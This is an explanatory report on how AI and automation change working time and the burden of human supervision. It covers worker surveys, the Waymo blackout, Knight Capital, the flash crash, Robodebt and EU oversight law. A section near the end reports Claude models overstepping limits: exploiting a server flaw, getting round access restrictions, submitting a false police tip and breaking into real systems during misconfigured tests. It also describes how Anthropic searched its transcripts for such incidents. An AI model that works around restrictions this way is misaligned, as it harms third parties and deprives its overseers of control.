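The most thorough survey comes from Denmark, where the statistics office can link people's answers to records of their earnings and hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots can easily help with, including accounting, teaching and software development. Users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their time, or just over an hour in a 40-hour week (TechRadar, *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*).

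The 2026 version of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, follows pay and hours until December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay and hours between people who used chatbots and similar people who didn't. They found no difference, and could rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains.

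If users had cut their recorded hours by the full 2.8%, the study would have detected it, so most of the saved time seems to have stayed within the official working day. But the records would not show whether someone quietly finished early or did unpaid work in the evening.

When the researchers asked users what they did with the saved time, 85% said they spent it on other tasks. About 30% spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. (People could evidently give more than one answer.)

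Some of the other tasks existed only because of AI. At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 8% of users had taken on new tasks, compared with about 17% at workplaces that promoted them. Of the new tasks related to AI, 35% were supervision, either reviewing the quality of its output or dealing with ethics and compliance.

Chatbots also created new work for 4% of people who had never used one. Among teachers who had never used one, the share was 10%, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use of AI. A survey that asks only users how much time they save would miss the extra time these teachers spend.

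### Rest or other work in South Korea

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found a similar saving in a survey of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. The Bank of Korea, where both authors work, funded the study. Workers who had used generative AI for work in the previous week reported that it reduced their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. These users made up 37.4% of the workforce, so the average saving across all workers was about 1.4%. About half of the users saved almost no time, some saved more than 20%, and a few needed more time than before.

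Suh and Oh also asked people how their output compared with before they used AI. People who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation was 0.008, where 1 would be a perfect match). They conclude that workers spent most of the saved time on leisure during working hours. Workers who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output was the same, so time savings that don't show up in productivity statistics may still benefit workers.

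This seems to contradict the Danish answers, but Suh and Oh's figures support a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. Leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work, which is about half an hour in a 40-hour week, or roughly a third of the time saved. The survey asked how AI had changed the time each of a person's main tasks took, so some of the remaining time may have gone into other tasks. Someone who writes the weekly report two hours faster and spends those two hours with customers has saved two hours on the report but gained no leisure.

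The Danish answers may err in the other direction, since people may not like to admit resting during paid hours. More than a third of the Korean users also reported that their output had fallen since they began using AI. Suh and Oh partly attribute this to inexperience with the tools, but it may also mean that many people struggle to estimate their output.

### How well people can judge a saving

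The estimated savings are much smaller than the errors people can make in estimating them. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, when they had taken 19% longer. If the Danish workers' estimate was off by three percentage points, they saved either nothing or twice what they reported. Surveying 25,000 people instead of 250 reduces random error, but it doesn't correct an error that most people make in the same direction.

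Time saved is hard to estimate because people have to compare their week with one that never happened. They can more easily report something they have experienced, such as a new duty or a lunch break spent at the keyboard, so the Danish figures on new tasks are probably more reliable than the 2.8% estimate of time saved.

Comparisons between groups are also more reliable than averages, provided that both groups misjudge their time in the same way. This is doubtful for the Danish finding that users reported larger savings at workplaces that encouraged them to use AI, because people whose employers are enthusiastic about AI may be more inclined to overestimate the time it saves.

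### Longer days, or more timestamps

In a time diary, people write down what they did at each time of day, so they don't have to estimate a whole week from memory. Diaries can show whether working hours have grown more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. But a diary that doesn't record AI use can't show who used it, and hours in an occupation may grow for another reason, such as stronger demand.

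For software developers, computer records can replace time diaries. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at one company before and after they adopted AI. Their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the time between their first and last recorded activity of the day grew by about 40 minutes. The share of activity more than five hours from a developer's usual time rose from 7% to 11%.

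As the paper acknowledges, these measures overstate any change in hours, because people who produce more also leave more timestamps. Suppose a developer works from nine to five and submits code at three random times. The first and last submissions are four hours apart on average. If the developer starts submitting code four times a day, the average gap grows to 4.8 hours, so the day looks 48 minutes longer even though the working hours haven't changed.

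Activity at unusual hours is better evidence, because submitting more code would not by itself change the share submitted at night. But an agent left running may record a change at nine in the evening while its user is having dinner.

Developers proposed many more code changes when they adopted AI, and about a third of the increase came from the extra days on which they were active. Adjusting for company-wide changes in the same month cut the increase by more than half, and extra days accounted for about half of what remained. Developers may have always worked on some of these days without submitting anything. If they did work extra days, a company that counts code changes would credit AI with output that came partly from developers giving up their free time.

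Anthropic's Economic Index offers weaker evidence about nights and weekends. The work people do with Claude at those times is more typical of well-paid occupations than the work they do with it during office hours. But Anthropic points out that well-paid people may have worked in the evenings before they had AI.

### How the work expanded at one company

Some of the extra work leaves no record, so researchers have to observe it in person. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed people at work two days a week, followed the company's internal messages and conducted more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them. In the *Harvard Business Review* article *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies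 It*, they report that employees worked faster, did a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked.

Much of the saved time went into additional tasks. Product managers and designers began to write code, and researchers took on engineering work. People also attempted work they would previously have outsourced, postponed or not done at all, which increased their output but not their free time.

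The new tasks also created work for engineers, who had to review and correct their colleagues' code, coach them and finish work those colleagues had started. The engineers often did this in chat messages or brief conversations at someone's desk, so a company that tracks only formal code reviews would miss it.

Expectations at this company also rose, mostly without explicit demands, because people could see how fast their colleagues had become. If AI cuts the time a team takes over a report from ten days to six, for example, the four days saved are free only until the manager starts to plan for six. After that, anyone who still takes ten days looks slow, even though their work is no worse than before. In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye described how extra effort gradually becomes standard performance.

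The remaining time often came in pieces too small to use. Employees sent instructions to AI at lunch, in meetings or just before leaving their desks, and some ran several agents at once. Each instruction took only a moment, but they had fewer real pauses and kept switching their attention.

The timing of supervision can change how much productive time a user has left. Suppose an agent works for two hours and needs two minutes of its user's attention every 15 minutes, or 16 minutes in all. The user has 104 minutes left for other work, in eight pieces of 13 minutes. If it takes 10 minutes to get back into a demanding task, only 3 minutes of each piece are productive, or 24 minutes in total. If the agent saved all its questions for the end, supervision would still take 16 minutes, but the user would lose 10 minutes only once and have 94 productive minutes.

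Ranganathan and Ye similarly recommend that companies hold non-urgent updates until a natural break. An agent that cannot continue without an answer would then wait longer, but as the example shows, this may be worthwhile when the user has other demanding work.

Ye was most surprised that people described momentum and new abilities while using AI, but that some felt busier and less able to switch off when they looked back over their work. Answers to a survey on time saved may therefore depend on when the researchers ask.

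The study covers only one company and has no comparison group, so some of the extra work may have had other causes. Technology companies also employ many people who enjoy trying new tools. The observations explain well how people can save time on one task after another and still not feel that they have any.

### Fatigue from supervising AI

In *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, most of them at the Boston Consulting Group, describe mental fatigue from using AI too much or constantly monitoring it. They surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies. Of those who used AI, 14% said yes when asked whether they had ever experienced this fatigue, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Someone who had experienced it only once would presumably also say yes, so the figure doesn't show how common it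 is on an ordinary day.

Supervising agents was more strongly linked to strain than any other way of working with AI. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that workers whose jobs demanded a lot of direct oversight rated their mental effort 14% higher, their mental fatigue 12% higher and their information overload 19% higher than others did. On a five-point scale, a 14% difference could be the difference between 3 and 3.4, which is noticeable but not severe.

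Workers reported both how much they supervised agents and how strained they felt in a single survey. People who are already exhausted may find supervision more demanding, and people with difficult jobs may have both more agents to supervise and more reasons to be tired. The result fits what Ranganathan and Ye observed, but it can't show how much of the fatigue would disappear without the agents.

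Workers who used two AI tools at the same time felt more productive than those who used one. Perceived productivity peaked at three tools and was lower beyond four, which resembles the plateau in the span formula. However, nobody assigned the tools at random, and someone may be using five because none does the job properly. One tool could also be a chatbot that sits idle for hours while another is an agent that needs input every few minutes, so three is not a reliable limit.

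Fatigue evidently does not always make people less enthusiastic about AI. Bedard and colleagues noticed it among people regarded as high performers, and those most at risk included early adopters excited about the technology. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about what AI would do for their pay, job security and sense of meaning. An employer who asks staff only whether they like their agents could easily overlook how tired they are.

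### Who gets the saved time

An employee who saves time may not get to decide how to use it. This was a source of conflict in *Working with AI*, Anthropic's interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. According to *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026), the interviews were anonymous, and the researchers chose the companies for variety, from trucking firms to hedge funds, rather than to represent the economy.

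Few of the benefits went to employees. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about the report, reports that of the uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output, 19% cut its costs, 7% benefited employees directly, and 1% gave them more rest. These are shares of examples from interviews, not of hours, and managers are more likely to mention benefits to the company.

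The 1% may also be too low because people have a reason to hide the time they save. One executive found that employees did not want to reveal how much time AI saved them, because they hoped to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs and the company would probably have given them other work. Payroll records would not show these hidden savings, and perhaps surveys would not either.

Some people saved their own time by making more work for their colleagues. Interviewees called this a "Claude grenade". A heavy user might send the IT team seven pages of AI-written instructions, or have Claude write an email to the whole company. According to an estimate in Huxiu's article, such a message can take seconds to send and more than ten minutes to decipher. If 30 people each spend ten minutes on one, they spend five hours in total, but the sender may still report saving time.

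Other employees built their own software. A quality inspector at a chemical plant with no programming experience made a program that monitors filtration, and found out from Claude that it was written in Python. Someone has to maintain such programs when they break or their author leaves. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard this way, but decided against it after working out the cost.

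Ranganathan and Ye saw expectations rise without anyone saying so, but some managers in these interviews made them explicit. They used AI-generated reports on workloads and error rates to ask people straight away why they had slowed down. Cawley (2026) highlights the finding that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched, in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs*. This gives workers even more reason to hide the time they save.

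A company can also use the saved time to hire fewer people. Suppose AI saves each member of a ten-person team 10% of their time. If one person leaves and the company doesn't replace them, the other nine have just enough time to do all the work. The company saves a salary, and the remaining employees gain no free time. About two-thirds of the companies told Anthropic that they had reduced hiring because of AI, while only two had eliminated jobs entirely through automation and laid people off.

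The Danish records do not show this effect. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired about as many people, including people early in their careers, as those that didn't, even though young people's employment had fallen across the exposed occupations. But those records end in 2024, when few people had agents that could take over a whole task. The interviews are two years more recent but rely on managers' own explanations for hiring less.

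Companies that reorganised around AI tried to move people towards tasks that AI can't yet do. This requires people who can judge AI's work, and some law firms have changed how they train junior lawyers to do so. AI now drafts some of the documents that juniors used to write, so they read the drafts with a senior lawyer to develop their judgment. The senior lawyer's time makes each draft more expensive to check, but the training may save the firm from a later shortage of lawyers who can judge AI's work.

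## Case reports from traffic, trading, welfare and online services

Surveys and usage logs mostly describe ordinary working days, whereas case reports describe days when delegated work went wrong. Inquiries, regulators and the companies involved write these reports, often with access to internal messages, so they can reconstruct who was responsible for supervising the work and what that person could see. The cases below involve roads, stock markets, welfare systems and websites that many people use, so much of the damage falls on people who delegated nothing.

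### Driverless cars and their remote helpers

A passenger in a Waymo robotaxi neither drives nor supervises the car. When the car's software has low confidence about what to do, it sends a query to a person in a distant office. In letters to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo and the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026) call this remote assistance and distinguish it from remote driving. The remote worker gives information or advice, and the vehicle's software decides whether to use it.

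At Waymo, each question from a car goes to an available helper certified for that kind of request. Some questions are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean, but for harder ones the helper may suggest a path around an obstacle. The car checks the path against what its sensors detect, and can reject it or wait, for instance until a cyclist has passed. The helper then takes the next question, usually from another car. According to Waymo, an answer takes a few seconds on average, and the car has usually resolved the question itself before the answer arrives. A specialised team in the United States handles collisions, the police and towing.

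Nobody at Waymo watches a particular car in case it needs help. This spares helpers the long, uneventful monitoring that people do badly in vigilance experiments, but they see only the problems a car has detected.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. By the span formula, this works only if each car needs less than 84 seconds of a helper's time an hour. If an answer takes 20 seconds, each car could ask about four questions an hour. Cars that are parked or charging ask fewer, so the others could ask more. Mileage is a clearer measure: the fleet drives over four million miles a week, so each helper on duty covers about 340 miles of driving an hour.

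Outsiders can't tell how close Waymo comes to this limit. In its letter to Senator Edward J. Markey, the company withheld its ratio of helpers to cars and the number of requests as trade secrets, but said that requests per mile had fallen. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office, reports that all seven companies he wrote to refused to disclose how often helpers step in, so outsiders can't calculate how much human attention a driverless trip still takes.

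Markey also objects that about half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines, without American driving licences, and have a slower connection. Their median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for helpers in the United States. The extra tenth of a second probably matters little, since helpers take seconds to answer anyway and the car does its own braking.

Wrong answers from helpers are a bigger concern. Federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a helper gave the car incorrect information. The car could reject bad advice, but that did not prevent the violation. A car that asks for help because it cannot interpret a scene may also be unable to tell that the answer is wrong.

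### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and Waymo (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for confirmation to a human helper first, and so many requests arrived at once that the helpers fell behind. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and Waymo eventually suspended its service.

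Suppose 70 helpers are on duty, each answer takes 30 seconds, and other cities take up half of the helpers' time. Answering one question from each of 1,500 cars would take about 21 minutes. By then many of the cars would have a new question, perhaps about the stalled car in front. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone may have to free these cars in a particular order, which is hard to arrange if the system treats each car as independent.

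Requesting confirmation is a precaution that takes little staff time when only one car does it. Waymo plans its staffing from past requests by city and time of day, which works as long as cars need help at different times. But cars that run the same software will tend to send the same request at the same time during a citywide blackout. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

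Much of the supervision then fell to the city. Its emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The mayor reached the company's executives almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reports, but a city can't rely on its mayor's calls to get parked cars moved. Police officers had to help clear robotaxis from at least four intersections, according to Futurism.

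SFCTA counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. Cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The calculation of net time freed should include all of this time, even though neither Waymo nor its passengers had to spend it.

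Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo has since updated its software to give cars more information about regional power cuts. It has also trained its hotline staff and begun to sort problems by urgency. The software update is probably the most useful of these changes, because it can prevent requests for help that people would otherwise have to answer. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

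Another robotaxi company, Zoox, told Markey that it monitors how busy its helpers are and puts fewer cars into service if necessary. This keeps the fleet small enough for the helpers to supervise on a busy evening, but it would not prevent a sudden rush of requests for help from cars already on the road. Missy Cummings, whose drone experiments measured how long machines wait for help, sees the power cut as a reason to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

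On 4 July 2026, several Waymos ran out of battery in heavy holiday traffic and had to be towed. Better answers to questions about dark traffic lights would not have helped. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* reports that a member of Congress has since proposed a law on hotlines and training for emergency crews.

### The crash record and the freeway ban

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. An independent study of about 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 76% lower in Phoenix, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in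 San Francisco* (2026).

Waymo's own analysis covers more than 270 million miles and finds 82% fewer crashes with injuries. Bryan Reimer of MIT cautions that the cars and software keep changing, so the older miles may be a poor guide to the present system. Crash rates also leave out most of what went wrong in the power cut, since a stopped car can delay an ambulance without hitting anything.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars had entered a construction closure on 5 November, and that another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the state's Department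 of Motor Vehicles found that cars were still entering construction zones.

The ban is consistent with the crash record, because the crash rate is an average over every kind of driving. A car can be safer than a person on average and still handle road closures badly. Waymo points out that the four incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but so few incidents are weak evidence. Even if one such mistake in ten led to a collision, there would be about a two-thirds chance of seeing no collisions in four incidents.

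Remote assistance may be of little use here, because a car that fails to recognise a closure is unlikely to request help. Waymo has paused driverless freeway rides everywhere and returned to freeway testing with a specialist behind the wheel. In California, driverless cars can return only when the company convinces the regulator that they reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles.

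### Ninety-seven unread warnings at Knight Capital

Stock traders delegated routine work to programs long before drivers did. In late July 2012, a technician at the American broker Knight Capital installed new software on the servers that passed customers' orders to the stock exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2013 order against the firm, the technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a signal that switched it on. The function kept sending orders even after it had filled the customer's request, because programmers had since moved the code that counted completed trades. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written rule requiring such a check.

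On 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system began emailing staff about an error involving the old function. It sent 97 emails before the opening, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read such emails when they arrived.

Once trading began, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the exchanges. Knight's staff needed about 45 minutes to stop them. At first they made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. Undoing the latest change is usually sensible, but the staff had misunderstood what the machines were doing. The operators Bainbridge described faced the same difficulty when they had to take over a plant without a feel for its current state.

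Knight lost more than $460 million. It had a tool that displayed its holdings, but the tool raised no automatic alarms, so someone had to be watching it. The account that received the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The firm accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit would have taken effect almost at once.

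The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking a rule that requires brokers to have automatic controls on the orders they send to the market. It also made the firm hire an independent consultant to review those controls. More attentive staff could have prevented the loss by reading the emails before the market opened, but after that they could not have reacted fast enough to prevent it.

### The flash crash and automatic halts

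Two years earlier, on 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply and largely recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the start of the fall to an investment company's sale of 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program instructed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The program finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size by the same company, in which people made some of the decisions, had taken more than five hours.

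The instruction was to sell contracts at 9% of trading volume, on the assumption that high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. But fast automatic traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding lasting demand. If this raises volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the 9% rule raises sales from 900 a minute to 4,500. A human trader would probably have slowed down as the price collapsed.

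Many trading firms had set their programs to pause after unusually large price movements so that staff could find out what was happening. Each pause was prudent, but so many firms paused at once that few buyers were left. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Similarly, robotaxis in San Francisco stopped as a precaution to request help and held up the rest of the traffic.

The futures exchange's own system ended the fall by halting trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. The pause worked without anyone having to identify the cause. The exchange disputed that the large sale had caused the crash, and American authorities later prosecuted a London trader whose fake orders, they alleged, had contributed.

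Regulators then introduced automatic halts for individual shares. Under the current rules, a share can trade only within a band around its recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. People still decide what a share is worth, but they no longer need to notice a problem within seconds.

Many trading halts can also happen at once, as on 24 August 2015, when there were nearly 1,300 in 471 shares and funds. Some of the funds held many different shares, and traders found these funds hard to value while some of those shares were not trading. Halts give people time to think, but they don't increase the number of decisions people can make in that time.

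### Robodebt and the missing officers

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a simple automated procedure, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare money it believed it had overpaid. A program compared the income people had reported each fortnight while on benefits with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match, the program could divide the annual figure by 26 and treat the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

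Averaging gives wrong results for anyone with an uneven income. Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the second half. Averaged over the year, the income is $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the program calculates that each of the 13 payments was $450 too high and claims back $5,850 that the person does not owe.

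Under the old procedure, officers examined each mismatch and could ask the employer for the actual pay records. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. By late 2016, the automated system was sending about 20,000 letters a week. The officers' checks had limited the number of cases, but they had also caught false debts before anyone had to pay them.

The agency passed the checking to the recipients, who had to prove their earnings, sometimes from several years earlier. If each recipient spent five hours searching for payslips and calling the agency, a week's letters would have created 100,000 hours of work. The agency's accounts would include the officers' time it had saved but not the recipients' hours.

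The government conceded that it had no legal basis for debts calculated only by averaging. A federal court later found that it had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, the government had expected to save more than $4 billion. The scheme saved about $400 million and cost about $970 million. The commission also heard from families of people who had taken their own lives after receiving debts.

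Government lawyers warned officials in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with the law. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that a debt based on averaging was invalid. The agency did not appeal, so the ruling did not become public. The agency kept averaging other people's incomes until November 2019.

Payments from recipients may have made the scheme look more accurate than it was. Many people paid because they had no payslips or assumed that the government was right, so a debt could be wrong even if nobody challenged it. If officers had fully investigated a random 100 of each week's 20,000 cases, they would soon have known roughly what share of the debts were false. This would have been about a quarter of their old workload. But officials might not have acted on the result, judging by their response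 to the legal warnings.

To repair the scheme, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, again required further evidence of what people had earned, and refunded hundreds of thousands of debts. The commission called for an independent body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

### Unintended actions on live websites

The averaging program followed its rule exactly, but agents built on language models can also act in ways nobody anticipated. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models doing this on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. For instance, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In another case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits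 a false tip* (2026), a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step.

The best-known incident happened on 18 July 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

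The website marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's staff had done some supervision before the run, through the instructions given to Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), these told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions protects only against actions its writer anticipated. If the agent had been allowed only to read pages, unless a person approved an exception,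 it could not have sent the tip. But someone would then have had to review every form in an automated test, or the test would have had to exclude forms.

Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Such an agent fails to report a problem when its user would most want to hear about it. Anthropic is changing how it trains Claude to make this behaviour less likely.

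*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. This protects other people's websites without using any human attention, but tests on simulated sites may reveal less about how models behave on real ones.

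Anthropic considers these incidents much less serious than four earlier ones, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, malicious software that Claude had published was installed on 15 real systems within about an hour. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations in the first three incidents had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them.

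Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these incidents. Anthropic found a fourth, from January, only in August, because the first search had overlooked the set of transcripts that contained it. Nobody had known that those tests had internet access, so more careful reading would not have helped.

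The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At one minute per transcript, that review would take a person about 77 working years. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding known incidents again does not prove that a search would detect unfamiliar ones.

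### Who could see the problem and stop it

The problems lasted for very different lengths of time.

| | Start or first warning | End or discovery | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Large sale begins, 2:32 pm | Automatic pause, 2:45 pm | 13 minutes |
| Knight Capital | First error email, 8:01 am | Staff stop the orders, about 10:15 am | 2¼ hours |
| False police tip | Claude submits the form, July 2026 | Anthropic tells the police, October 2026 | 81 days |
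| Robodebt | Lawyers' advice, December 2014 | Government stops relying on averages, November 2019 | Almost 5 years |

The flash crash ended soonest because thousands of traders could see the prices and the exchange could halt trading automatically. Each recipient of a Robodebt letter saw only their own debt and had no power over the rest. The officials who could have stopped the scheme received the warnings but did not suffer the consequences of ignoring them. Faster detection would have helped at Knight and with the police tip, but Robodebt needed someone with both the authority and a reason to act.

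An organisation that delegates a task to an autonomous agent has less reason to limit the time spent supervising it when outsiders do the supervising. Similarly, a firm in Catalini and colleagues' model skips checks that mostly protect other people. In San Francisco, Waymo has accepted that emergency crews should not have to remove its cars, but accepting this does not by itself compensate the crews for their time.

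The repairs also relied on people to different degrees. Robodebt's repair put human judgment back into individual cases, which was possible because a debt can wait a few weeks. In trading, regulators relied on automatic limits because a person cannot react within a second. Robotaxis need both automatic responses and human judgment. The car has to brake by itself, but a person can take longer to decide how to move a stranded car, unless 1,500 are stranded at once.

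### Failures without a denominator

These cases do not show how often delegation fails. Investigators wrote about Knight because it lost $460 million, and they don't usually report on brokers whose software updates go well. The cases also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. If Anthropic had not searched its records, the false tip would probably have remained in a police database as spam.

Even when the number of cases is known, the right denominator can be unclear. Three break-ins in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, but those transcripts came from tests in which models were instructed to hack. Four in 481 million runs is about one in 120 million, but most of those runs probably had no internet access. Neither figure estimates the risk that an agent doing an ordinary task, such as booking a holiday, will break into a computer.

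The best data are on driverless cars, because researchers can compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers. There is no such comparison for blocked roads. Human drivers also break down, enter closed lanes and hold up ambulances. To find out whether robotaxis do so more often, a city would have to record the minutes of obstruction per million miles for both, and the time its crews spend clearing the road.

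## Laws and policies that require a human overseer

After Robodebt, the Australian government put human judgment back into cases that a program had been deciding. Many other laws and policies require that, from the start, whoever builds or uses an automated system let a person watch it, overrule it or make the final decision. People in experiments on overseers often missed mistakes, so how well these rules work depends largely on what they require beyond a person's presence.

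### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires builders of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The builder can put them into the system or tell the organisation that will use it which ones to put in place.

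Article 14 then lists what the overseer must be able to do. The example on the right is an agent that shortlists job applicants.

| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | Know that it reads foreign degrees badly, and notice if it starts rejecting them all |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Remember that a confident ranking can be wrong |
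| Interpret its output correctly | Know that a score of 80 is a rank among applicants, not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Interview someone it rejected |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Halt the run before any rejection letters go out |

The clause on over-reliance requires only awareness, which may achieve little. In the Commission's own experiment, recruiters and bankers who were warned about the discriminatory system followed it no less than the fair one. Stopping a system in a safe state is also difficult. If an agent is halfway through moving 10,000 customer records, pressing a stop button may leave half of them in each system, and the robotaxis in San Francisco became a hazard when they stopped at intersections.

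Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them misses one false match in five and they err independently, both will miss only one in 25. The second check helps less if the same resemblance fools them both. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, even though a false match there can lead to someone being detained.

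None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to cover stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the EU postponed the requirements so that companies would have technical standards and guidelines first. The stand-alone group covers AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that writes ordinary software or books holidays probably falls outside this group, so Article 14 will not apply to much of the delegation described in usage records.

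The Act also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* notes.

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (Article 22, as adopted in 2016). Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but someone who has consented can still ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

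Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could easily avoid it by paying an employee to click "approve" on every automated refusal. The British data protection regulator tries to close this gap with guidance stating that rubber-stamping a decision does not exempt it.

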